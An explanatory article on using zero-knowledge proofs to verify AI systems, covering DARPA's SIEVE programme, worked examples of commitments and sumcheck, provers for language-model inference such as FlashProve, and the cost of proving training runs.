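# The limits of zero-knowledge proofs for verifying AI systems: from DARPA's SIEVE programme to frontier models

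## What DARPA's SIEVE programme proved, and at what cost

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret inputs behind it. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that such proofs exist for every statement whose evidence a computer can check quickly. For decades, though, they took far too much computation to use on anything large.

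A developer may want to keep a model's weights and training data secret, while a customer, an auditor or a foreign government wants to know that an answer came from the promised model, or that training followed agreed rules. Running and training a model are computations like any other, so a zero-knowledge proof could in principle satisfy both sides. In practice, the main obstacle is the computing resources such proofs require. This was the subject of SIEVE (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation), a four-year programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

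### A proof in miniature

*JSTprove* (2025), a paper on proofs for machine learning, lists the three standard properties of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the private inputs beyond whether the statement is true.

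Kimberlee Model (2023), in *Introducing the SIEVE Circuit-IR*, offers a tiny example from inside the programme. Both parties know the two short sides of a triangle, 3 and 4. The prover alone holds the long side, 5, and wants to show that the triangle is right-angled. (Anyone can work out this particular secret, but the mechanics are the same for one that nobody can.)

The two parties first write the statement as a circuit, a list of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The arithmetic uses a finite field, here the numbers 0 to 126, where counting wraps round to 0 after 126. The circuit squares the three sides to get 9, 16 and 25. It can only test whether a value equals zero, so it computes 9 + 16 − 25. To subtract 25, it multiplies 25 by 126, which acts as −1 in this field, and adds the result, 102. The total is 127, which wraps round to 0. The secret 5 and the intermediate values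 that depend on it are the private values the proof has to account for, together called the witness.

The prover must also be unable to change the witness halfway through, and this is the job of a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes a value without revealing it. Chenkai Weng (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes the kind that several SIEVE teams used. The verifier holds one secret number Δ for the whole session and a fresh random key K for each value. The prover holds the value x and a tag M, where

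M = K + Δ·x.

If Δ is 10 and K is 20, the tag for x = 5 is 70. A prover who later wants to claim that x was 6 needs the tag 80, but without knowing Δ can only guess it, with one chance in 127 of being right. Real protocols use fields so large that guessing has almost no chance of working. Additions take almost no extra work, because each party can add up its own tags or keys without talking to the other. Multiplications need extra messages, so people who work on these proofs measure a statement by its number of multiplication gates.

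The toy example also accepts a wrong answer, 122. In its arithmetic, 122 is equivalent to −5, whose square is 25, but no triangle has sides 3, 4 and 122. Soundness applies only to the circuit, so somebody still has to check that the circuit matches the claim in plain English.

### What DARPA asked for

By 2019 some cryptocurrencies were using zero-knowledge proofs. Those proofs are tiny and quick to check, but the work of producing them generally grows faster than the size of the statement. This matters little for a small payment, but DARPA called it an "insurmountable efficiency bottleneck" for complex statements in its call for proposals, *Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE)* (2019). It wanted proofs about statements with billions of gates, including programs whose path depends on chance or on secret data, with work that grew no faster than the statement.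 The target for computing time on a modern desktop was under 10 microseconds per gate after 18 months, falling to 0.1 microseconds by the end of the programme. For some uses, DARPA would also accept a proof that took a day on powerful computers.

The work began in spring 2020. Galois, a research company in Portland, Oregon, won a $12.6 million contract that April, and Stealth Software Technologies in Los Angeles won $8.5 million for the first phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020). The security firm Trail of Bits, the Estonian company Cybernetica, the research institute SRI and many universities also took part. Boston University's *BU RISCS Researchers Win Two Grants from DARPA* describes two further grants of $4 million each, for proofs in legal settings and proofs that would survive quantum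 computers. Some teams built front ends, which turn a real-world claim into a circuit, and others built back ends, which prove the claim. A shared circuit language connected the two. Galois completed its part in 2024.

### Proving a flaw without revealing it

The best-documented results concern software bugs. A researcher who finds a serious flaw can publish it and endanger users, or tell the vendor privately and risk being ignored. A zero-knowledge proof lets the researcher show that the flaw exists without revealing the details.

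The Galois tool, described in *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023), translates a C, C++ or Rust program into a simple instruction set and then into a circuit over a field of roughly 2^128 elements. The circuit checks a complete record of one run of the program. For each step, it confirms that the instruction at that point takes the machine from its recorded state before the step to its recorded state after. A separate part of the circuit sorts all memory operations by address and time and confirms that each read returns the value last written to that address. Further checks detect the flaw itself, such as a write past the end of a buffer. The prover's witness is the malicious input and the record of the run.

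Hiding the path a program takes adds a lot of work to the proof. If the verifier must not learn which instruction ran at step 500, a naive circuit for that step has to be able to check every possible instruction. Cheesecloth avoids some of this work by hard-coding stretches of the program while hiding the order in which the run visits them. It also runs the program publicly until it first uses secret data, which cut the OpenSSL run from 25 million steps to 1.3 million.

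Galois tracked three targets over the years: GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance; FFmpeg, a widely used video library; and OpenSSL, which contained Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The first and last times below come from Galois' *SIEVE*, the company's summary of its work. The gate counts and middle times come from Cuéllar and colleagues.

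| Program | Multiplication gates | First time | 2023 paper | March 2024 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 26.7 million | 17 min (Oct 2020) | 3 min 40 s | 1 min 33 s | 11× |
| FFmpeg | 673 million | 1 h 47 min (Apr 2021) | 1 h 22 min | 10 min 29 s | 10× |
| OpenSSL | 17 billion | 2 days 23 h (Apr 2022) | 36 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min | 9× |

In Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*, the research engineer James Parker describes "orders of magnitude improvements in performance" and gives GRIT as the example. GRIT improved elevenfold, which is one order of magnitude, and the other two improved slightly less. Some of that gain came from shorter statements rather than faster cryptography. Kurt Pan's notes on a DARPA talk, *Zero Knowledge at DARPA* (2021), put an early GRIT proof at 57 million multiplications, about twice the later count. Better hardware may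 account for part of the rest, since Galois does not state which machines produced its first and last times.

The claim of an improvement by orders of magnitude is easier to defend for single gates. *I Was Told There Would be Blockchain* (Baron, 2023), a set of slides by the DARPA manager who ran SIEVE, shows the time for one AND gate falling from 450 nanoseconds to 4.5, a factor of a hundred. But an AND gate handles single bits, while Cheesecloth multiplies 128-bit numbers. Dividing the 2023 OpenSSL time by its gate count gives nearly 8 microseconds per multiplication, on a server with 128 cores. That is far slower than DARPA's target of 0.1 microseconds on a desktop, even allowing for the target also counting gates that need little computation.

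An ordinary processor runs 1.3 million simple instructions in about a millisecond. Proving them took a day and a half, so the proving overhead (the time to prove a computation divided by the time to run it) was on the order of a hundred million. Much of that overhead comes from hiding which path the program takes. A neural network mostly performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever its input, so it should avoid most of that extra work.

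The work still achieved what DARPA had asked for, a proof about 17 billion multiplications that covers real C code written without cryptography in mind. All three flaws were already public and patched, so the proofs were tests of the method and not live disclosures. The statement being proved also reveals some information. In the OpenSSL case, the verifier learns limits on the number of steps and the length of the malicious request, and something about the kinds of instruction involved.

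Trail of Bits, another SIEVE team, proved that it could open a smart lock without showing how. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reports that the team's proofs took 23 to 256 seconds to check. SRI produced implementations with machine-checked mathematics, which matters because a coding mistake in the verifier's software can ruin soundness just as a broken cipher can.

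### Who is convinced

The Galois proofs are interactive, meaning that the prover and verifier exchange messages throughout. For OpenSSL, those messages came to 460 GB. The proofs convince only the verifier. Because the verifier knows Δ and K, it can compute a valid tag for any value and could fabricate the whole exchange, so a recording proves nothing to a third party. A verifier could also secretly give Δ to the prover, who could then "prove" anything.

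A succinct proof, by contrast, is much smaller and faster to check than the computation it covers. In its non-interactive form, the SNARK, the prover makes it once and anyone can check it later. But making it takes the prover more time and memory. Weng estimates that the interactive approach proves 10 to 1,000 times faster than SNARKs and similar systems, and it can process a statement piece by piece in a constant amount of memory, where the alternatives often need hundreds of gigabytes. According to Pan's notes, a Stealth proof with a trillion AND gates took 18.6 hours and about 1.1 terabytes of traffic.

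SIEVE mostly backed interactive protocols. *SIEVE Circuit IR Specification* (Parker, Model and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme as being about "(mostly interactive)" protocols, and the back ends from Galois and from Stealth with Northwestern University both rely on tags of the kind described above. But the company Ligero contributed a system whose proofs are smaller than the circuit, and the programme's quantum-resistant strand included non-interactive proofs.

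An interactive proof may be enough when a single auditor is examining a single company. In an agreement among twenty states, the prover would have to repeat the session with each state, or the other nineteen would have to trust whichever one did the checking. If the statement were as large as the OpenSSL one, each session would take hours of computing and hundreds of gigabytes. A company with millions of customers could not run a separate session with each of them.

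### From software bugs to neural networks

The closest link between this work and AI is Mystique, a system for proving that a neural network produced a given result. Weng, Yang and colleagues (*Mystique*, 2021) built it partly at Northwestern, which Galois' *SIEVE Circuit IR Version 2.1.0 Release* lists among the SIEVE collaborators. Mystique also uses the same family of interactive protocols. These close ties do not establish that SIEVE paid for Mystique.

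Unlike the triangle, a neural network mixes calculations that suit different representations of numbers. Matrix multiplication suits a large finite field, while steps such as taking the larger of two numbers are easier bit by bit. Ordinary networks also use fractions, which a finite field lacks. Mystique introduced efficient ways to convert between these representations during a proof. The tests used image classifiers with 62,000, 23.5 million and 42.5 million parameters, pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and two rented cloud machines with 32 GB of memory each. With both the model and the picture secret, proving one classification took about 6 seconds, 5.5 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. Accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points on the two larger networks.

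The headline time for ResNet-101, the largest network, is 28 minutes, about 19 of which are spent showing that the weights in the proof match a public commitment. Without that step the proof would take about 9 minutes, but the verifier would know only that *some* network gave the answer, and the developer could swap in another one for the next question. The developer can do this step once for many queries in one session, but must repeat it for each new verifier.

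*zkCNN*, published the same year (2021), reports generating a succinct proof of a classification by VGG16, a network with 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds. The proof is 341 kilobytes and takes 59.3 milliseconds to check. Mystique needed 1.27 GB of traffic for its 23.5-million-parameter network. The networks and machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't show Weng's factor of 10 to 1,000 in favour of interactive proofs. This is probably because zkCNN exploits the regular structure of such networks, while general-purpose systems have to handle any circuit. Succinct provers have since become much faster. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's overview of published figures, cites a 2025 result of 2.2 seconds for VGG16 on one processor core. Mystique's times are now out of date, but tying a proof to committed weights still adds overhead.

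### What SIEVE left out

One of the examples in DARPA's call was a proof that a machine-learning classifier was trained on permitted data, without revealing the data. Galois's closing account covers software flaws, hardware designs (in a project with General Electric) and an Estonian subsidy for electric cars, but no proof of that kind. The programme's showpieces also did not include proving the training of a large model, which repeats something like Mystique's computation an enormous number of times and also updates the weights.

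The call also barred the teams building proof systems from relying on secure hardware such as Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor. This kept the guarantees purely mathematical, but it meant SIEVE did not explore whether trusted chips could handle the parts of a job that take too much computation to prove.

Zero-knowledge proofs also cannot verify what happens outside the computer. In the Estonian project, drivers prove that they covered enough kilometres inside the country without handing over their travel history. According to Baron's slides, a device in the car records its position and signs the data. The proof establishes that the signed record meets the terms of the subsidy, but not that the device was ever in that car. Similarly, a proof about an AI model covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove, not what else ran on the same machines.

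## Proving that a language model produced an output

A customer of a hosted language model can't see which model wrote a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service can secretly swap in a cheaper model, or an attacker can tamper with the reply. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

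A zero-knowledge proof could show that the model with a particular published fingerprint produces a particular reply to a particular prompt. Mystique and zkCNN proved statements of this kind for image classifiers in 2021. Today's language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than those classifiers, and they run once for every token (a word or part of a word) they write.

### Proving one layer

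Most of these proofs combine commitments, lookup tables and a technique called sumcheck, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

The provider first commits to the weights, once per model. A provider with many customers needs a commitment that anyone can check, which rules out the tags in the SIEVE protocols. One common method encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, so that each weight affects much of the encoded data. It then builds a Merkle tree over that data, in which each hash is computed from the two hashes below it. The top hash is the public commitment, and changing any weight would change it.

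The bulk of a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer has the secret weights

W = [1 2; 3 4]

and receives the input (5, 6). Its outputs are 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39. The verifier can't redo this sum without W, and a real layer has millions of weights. The sumcheck protocol replaces the full calculation with a random test that a wrong answer almost never passes. With the same wrap-around numbers as in the triangle example (0 to 126), it works as follows:

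1. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and uses it to blend the two outputs into one: (1 − 3)·17 + 3·39 = 83. The same blend of the two rows of W gives (7, 8). If the outputs are right, 7·5 + 8·6 must also equal 83.
2. The prover takes the line that passes through 7 and 8, which is 7 + t, and the line through 5 and 6, which is 5 + t. It sends their product, p(t) = 35 + 12t + t². The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 35 + 48 = 83.
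3. The verifier picks a second random number, say t = 10, and gets p(10) = 255, which wraps round to 1. This has to match the product of the two lines at that point, 17 · 15, which is also 255.

The 17 in the last step depends only on the weights, so the prover justifies it by opening the commitment. It reveals a few random positions in the Merkle tree and shows that they fit both the fingerprint and the number 17. The 15 depends only on the layer's input, which came from the previous layer, so the 15 becomes the claim to check there. The proof works backwards layer by layer until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier already has.

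Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the second output was 40. The blend becomes 86, so before it learns t, the prover has to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 86. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false one passes with a probability of at most 2 in 127. Real systems use much larger fields, which makes this probability far smaller.

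Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms left, so even a sum of 4,096 terms takes only 12 rounds. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while the extra work for sumcheck grows only as n². So for large matrices, checking the product takes less arithmetic than computing it.

Between the matrix products, a language model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. Here the two parties agree on a table of every valid input and output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Take the function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. If the layer used the pairs (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1) again, the prover declares that it used one row twice and another row once. Random numbers from the verifier turn the two rows into single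 values a and b and supply a test point X, and the verifier checks that

1/(X − a) + 1/(X − b) + 1/(X − a) = 2/(X − a) + 1/(X − b).

A false pair such as (−2, 1) would add a term on the left that no term on the right could cancel. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them too.

Two additions turn this into a zero-knowledge SNARK. First, the messages in the example leak information about W, so real protocols mask them with random values. Second, the prover computes each "random" number by hashing all the messages so far, which removes the need for a live verifier but still stops the prover from choosing convenient values.

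### Where the time goes

If sumcheck is so efficient, most of the overhead must come from elsewhere. Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found several causes.

One reason proving is slow is that AI chips are designed to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits in older designs. A single 256-bit multiplication requires many smaller ones. Until very recently, provers also did not use a GPU's tensor cores, which perform most of the computation in AI.

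The witness is also far larger than the model, because it includes every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve, a prover for small language models, on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. The weights take up about half a gigabyte at 16 bits each. The prover needed 60 GB of RAM for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024, nearly 500 times the size of the weights. It must make separate commitments to much of this data. Xia and colleagues cite a published result in which committing to 268 million numbers and proving a claim about them took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

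Moving data took at most 8% of the time in every case measured, but memory often determined whether a proof could run at all. DeepProve crashed on a GPU with 40 GB of memory but ran on one with 80 GB. A 7-billion-parameter model failed in every configuration tested.

The slowest step varies between systems. In zkLLM, an older prover, opening commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens, at 36% of the total. At 2,048 tokens, recomputing the witness took the most, at 44%. Doubling the input raised the time per layer only from 34 to 48 seconds, partly because opening the weights takes about the same time regardless of the text's length. The overhead compared with running the layer fell from 341 to 249 times. In another system, sumcheck took over 80% of the time. A chip that speeds up one step will therefore help some provers a lot and others very little.

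### The copy and the original

The circuits described above work with whole numbers. Language models usually run in floating point, a format that keeps a set number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Reproducing each rounding in a circuit adds a lot of work, so most provers convert the model to fixed point, where each value is a whole-number multiple of a small fixed unit. They then prove a forward pass of the converted copy.

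The copy can produce a different output from the original. The original can also produce different outputs from the same input, because rounding makes the result of floating-point addition depend on the order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the machine adds the 4s one at a time, since 1,004 rounds back to 1,000. It gives 1,010 if the machine adds the 4s to each other first. GPUs can add in different orders depending on the chip and on how many requests they are handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two candidates are nearly tied, and that can change the rest of the reply.

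A proof about the fixed-point copy doesn't establish what the GPU computed. If the proved reply differs from the one the customer received, the customer can't tell whether rounding or cheating caused the difference. The simplest fix is to use the fixed-point copy to answer customers as well. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that 12-bit whole numbers closely preserve the output of small language models, and running the model this way would also produce the witness with almost no extra work. The fixed-point copy would still have to give identical results on different hardware, which they list as an open question.

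### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved inference on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds without a GPU. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), presenting their own system in *DeepProve*, call zkGPT a partial proof of concept for a single token and write that zkLLM handles only specific components.

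DeepProve proves a whole reply at once, which avoids making a new proof for every token as the text grows. The server generates the text as usual, and the prover then shows that each token in the finished text follows from the ones before. At its fastest, DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and splitting the work across machines raises the top rate to 1,855. Xia and colleagues repeated one of the slower settings on their own machine and got 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 the developers had reported.

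Two much faster systems appeared in the second half of 2026. Attestable, an Israeli startup, published results for Gemma 4 31B in August. The company has raised $20 million, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

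| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per proof | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 2,048 | 2.6 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | about 32 | 1.5 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 512 | 1.1 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 16,000 | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 GPU | 1,024 | 110 |

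These are the developers' own figures, with the rates for the first three converted to seconds. The systems differ in hardware, number formats and security levels, so the differences between rows don't measure how much better one method is than another.

At 53 tokens a second, the model computation that Attestable proves is about 0.3% of what an H100 can do at its peak. Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, according to Modular's *Gemma 4 31B*, so it uses all its weights for every token. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 62 billion operations, and 53 tokens a second takes about 3.3 trillion operations a second. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

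Attestable's prover is roughly as fast as an H100 GPU serving one user. The GPU has to read all 62 GB of the model's 16-bit weights from memory for each token, and it reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 54 tokens a second. Commercial providers, however, serve many users at once, so each read of the weights advances many replies. A well-run server might reach a third of the chip's peak computing speed, and proving is about a hundred times slower than that.

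Anthropic's direct measurement for FlashProve is in the same range. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model with standard software, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At FlashProve's rate, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds.

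That rate depends on proving many replies together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. Proving a batch takes almost four minutes, so customers would get the reply first and the proof later. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

The two systems differ most in how much outsiders can inspect. Attestable's technical post, as noze summarises it, describes "alpha results" with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The system proves the non-linear functions in floating point but rounds all matrix products to 8-bit whole numbers, so some of the mismatch between copy and original remains unless the served model rounds the same way. The post did not name the proof system or include a soundness analysis, and the company had released nothing outsiders could use to rerun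 the tests. Outsiders therefore could not check its claim of 100 bits of security, which means that a forgery would take about 2^100 attempts.

Anthropic published FlashProve's code and protocol, along with computer-checked proofs of its soundness and zero-knowledge properties. However, the paper, the checked protocol and the running code are three separate versions, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. A mismatch can be serious. In the reworked zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues used for some tests, nothing tied the weight values to the claim, so a proof still passed after somebody changed the weights.

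### Checking a few paths

A customer who only wants to catch a provider using the wrong model may not need a full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the server commits to the value of every neuron in the run. The verifier then picks a random output neuron, recomputes it from the neurons that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. This cuts the prover's time from minutes to milliseconds.

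The first method tried, checking single neurons anywhere in the network, failed because a cheating server's inconsistencies tend to appear only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passes. A full path has to cross the late layers and end at the input, which the server can't change. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the path check caught every case in which the server substituted a model that behaved very differently.

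The path check provides less certainty than sumcheck, which covers every multiplication. The path check relies on the observation that models with very different outputs also differ internally. Its main guarantee covers a server that runs a substantially different model. It does not cover every way of forging the internal values, although the three natural attacks that Anchuri and colleagues tried all failed. A model with one small, targeted change may also be hard to catch.

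Repeating the check helps catch providers who cheat often. If each check had only a 5% chance of catching a swapped model, a provider who swapped it for 100 replies would have a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. But a provider who tampered with one important reply would escape 95% of the time. The check also reveals some of the model's internal values, so it isn't zero-knowledge, and a lab that keeps its weights secret couldn't use it without further protection.

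### The distance to frontier models

Model size is less of an obstacle than it was two years ago. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time. FlashProve's work grows mainly with the number of parameters in use. It also streams the weights through the GPU in pieces, so the whole model never has to fit on the chip. Committing to all 400 billion parameters takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) instead merges many small proofs into one for a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If a frontier model used ten times as many parameters per token as Maverick, FlashProve would slow down but still handle roughly 11 tokens a second per GPU.

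A large parameter count doesn't guarantee a large computation, though. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that let it replace a huge model's computation with a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the provider committed to those weights. A customer therefore needs some reason to trust the fingerprint, such as an independent evaluation of the model behind it.

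Context length is a harder problem. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of text, and Attestable stops at 16,000. Gemma 4 31B itself accepts 256,000. In standard attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so going from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplies the comparisons by about 256. Each comparison adds values to the witness.

At FlashProve's overhead, a provider that proved every reply would need 70 to 95 extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving one reply in a hundred would still nearly double the number of GPUs, while proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 10%. An auditor could work with such a sample if the provider commits to all its replies before it learns which ones it must prove.

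## Proving that a model was trained as claimed

An inference proof can show that a reply came from a particular model, but not how the developer trained that model. A regulator may want to confirm that no medical records went into the training data. Two governments that have agreed to limit training may want to know how much computing power a training run used. A proof of training would let the developer answer such questions without revealing the data or the weights.

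### What one step involves

Take the layer from the inference example, with weights

W = [1 2; 3 4],

input (5, 6) and outputs (17, 39). Suppose the right outputs were (16, 41), so the errors are 1 and −2. The backward pass now works out how much each weight contributed. If the developer measures error as half the sum of the squared differences, the gradient for a weight is the error of its output times the input it multiplied:

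[1·5 1·6; −2·5 −2·6] = [5 6; −10 −12].

The layer also passes the errors back to the layer before it, weighted by W. The first input receives 1·1 + 3·(−2) = −5 and the second 2·1 + 4·(−2) = −6. Finally the optimiser, the rule that changes the weights, moves each weight a little way against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are

[0.95 1.94; 3.10 4.12].

The same input now gives 16.39 and 40.22, which is closer to the targets.

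The forward pass needs one matrix product and the backward pass adds two of about the same size, so a training step takes roughly three times the arithmetic of inference. Sumcheck can handle all three products. The weight update is more awkward because large models mostly use optimisers such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other. The proof has to cover that division and square root for every weight at every step.

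Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in inference. If the proof's fixed-point unit is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015, an update of 0.000001 rounds to zero. The weight then never changes, even if many such updates have the same sign. A smaller unit solves this but makes the numbers in the proof larger.

Proving that one training step was computed correctly shows little about the whole run. The developer has to commit to the dataset before training, for example with a Merkle tree, and show that each step used the next batch in an agreed order. Otherwise it could skip some examples and repeat others. It must also show that each step started from exactly the weights that the previous step produced, or it could splice together pieces of different runs.

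The random choices in training matter for a similar reason. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes a developer who reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. The developer could then disown the earlier runs. Shavit proposes generating the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that an inspector can confirm that they don't come from earlier training.

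Even a proof that covers every training step starts from a prepared dataset. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) found no system that connects every stage from raw data to the final reply, and collecting and cleaning the data is one of the gaps. A developer could therefore prove that it trained on certain files without proving where the files came from.

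### From small networks to adapters

Training steps must run in order, but once a block of them has run, the prover has all the values and can work on every layer and step in parallel. *zkDL* (2023) used this to group similar operations from many steps and prove each group together. Balan and colleagues report that proving took less than a second per update for an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 examples.

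Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove one iteration on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure, along with a proof size of 1.63 MB and a checking time of 130 milliseconds. The gap between Kaizen and zkDL is not a fair measure of the two methods, because VGG-11 reuses each weight at many positions in an image, so its parameter count understates the work. Still, proving 10,000 iterations at Kaizen's speed would take about 100 days.

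*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended proofs of training from models with millions of parameters to models with billions. Its system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves fine-tuning steps on Llama and OPT models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It can handle models this large because almost all of their parameters stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A, which together form an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, contains 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

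VeriLoRA trains one adapter per layer, on a single matrix in the attention mechanism. The proof still has to cover the forward pass through the whole model and the propagation of errors back through every layer. But the prover doesn't have to compute gradients for the frozen matrices, update them or commit to new versions of them, as it would if the model were trained from scratch.

On one A100 GPU, proving a step took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter one. Checking the proof took 2 to 4 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of running the step without a proof. Each step used only one training example, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At 249 seconds a step, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples one at a time would take about three days of proving on one GPU, plus the commitments. A company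 could accept that delay for a small but sensitive job, such as adapting a model to hospital records.

Checking a separate proof for every step of a long training run would be a burden. Xia and colleagues also list a newer system, VFT, which folds the step proofs into one certificate that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. VFT needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but Xia and colleagues don't give the model size, so its speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

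### The price of a frontier run

People who design ways to verify AI agreements have mostly looked for methods that need less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. In Shavit's scheme, the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the settings, the data order and regular snapshots of the weights. An inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring snapshots and re-runs only the training between them, on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same training produce slightly different weights, so the inspector accepts a small difference. Other researchers have since built fake transcripts that pass the original version of this check.

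A zero-knowledge proof would not need the trusted cluster or the tolerance for drift. But Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one, and VeriLoRA's is about 100,000%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a far higher figure of about 500,000 times, but this is a back-of-the-envelope estimate in a footnote, and it is for inference rather than training. The estimate starts from the 803 seconds that zkLLM took to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, and assumes that each proof covers roughly one token. Without proofs, the same model reached 668 tokens a second in a benchmark on the same type of GPU. Multiplying 803 by 668 gives about 536,000.

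The weak point of this estimate is that it assumes a single token. zkLLM's proof covered 2,048 tokens, which lowers the overhead to about 260 times. That figure is probably too low for training, which uses existing text, because a GPU processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. An A100 at half its peak speed could run the 2,048-token pass in about a third of a second, which would put the overhead at around 2,400 times, the same order of magnitude as VeriLoRA's.

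Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost roughly $60 million to $120 million at $2 to $4 an hour. Multiplying that cost by the factors below gives only rough estimates, because none of the groups behind the factors has applied them to a run like this.

| Overhead | Where the factor comes from | Cost of proving the run |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 94 times | FlashProve, for inference | $4 billion to $11 billion |
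| 1,000 times | VeriLoRA, for training adapters | $60 billion to $120 billion |
| 500,000 times | Baker and colleagues' estimate, for inference | $30 trillion to $60 trillion |

The last row implies a cost equal to a large share of the world's annual economic output, but it rests on the one-token assumption and is best ignored. The middle row is more useful and corresponds to 31 billion GPU-hours, or three and a half years on a million H100s.

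That middle figure may be too low. It leaves out VeriLoRA's commitments, and full training also needs gradients and optimiser updates for all 405 billion weights. A GPU working on one example at a time is also inefficient, so the plain step is slow and the overhead looks smaller than it would in a well-run cluster. The method also fits some later stages of training badly, such as reinforcement learning, where the developer can't commit to the data in advance because the model produces much of it during training.

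The estimate may also be too high, because large batches spread the fixed work of proving over more tokens. Xia and colleagues found that VeriLoRA, like zkLLM, takes about as long to open the weights for a short text as for a long one, and Llama's batches contained millions of tokens. Even committing to new weights after every step may be practical. At FlashProve's 39 minutes per commitment, a million steps would take 650,000 GPU-hours, or about 2% of the original run. Committing to Adam's two averages as well would roughly triple that. VeriLoRA also builds on methods from zkLLM, and newer inference provers are far faster than zkLLM.

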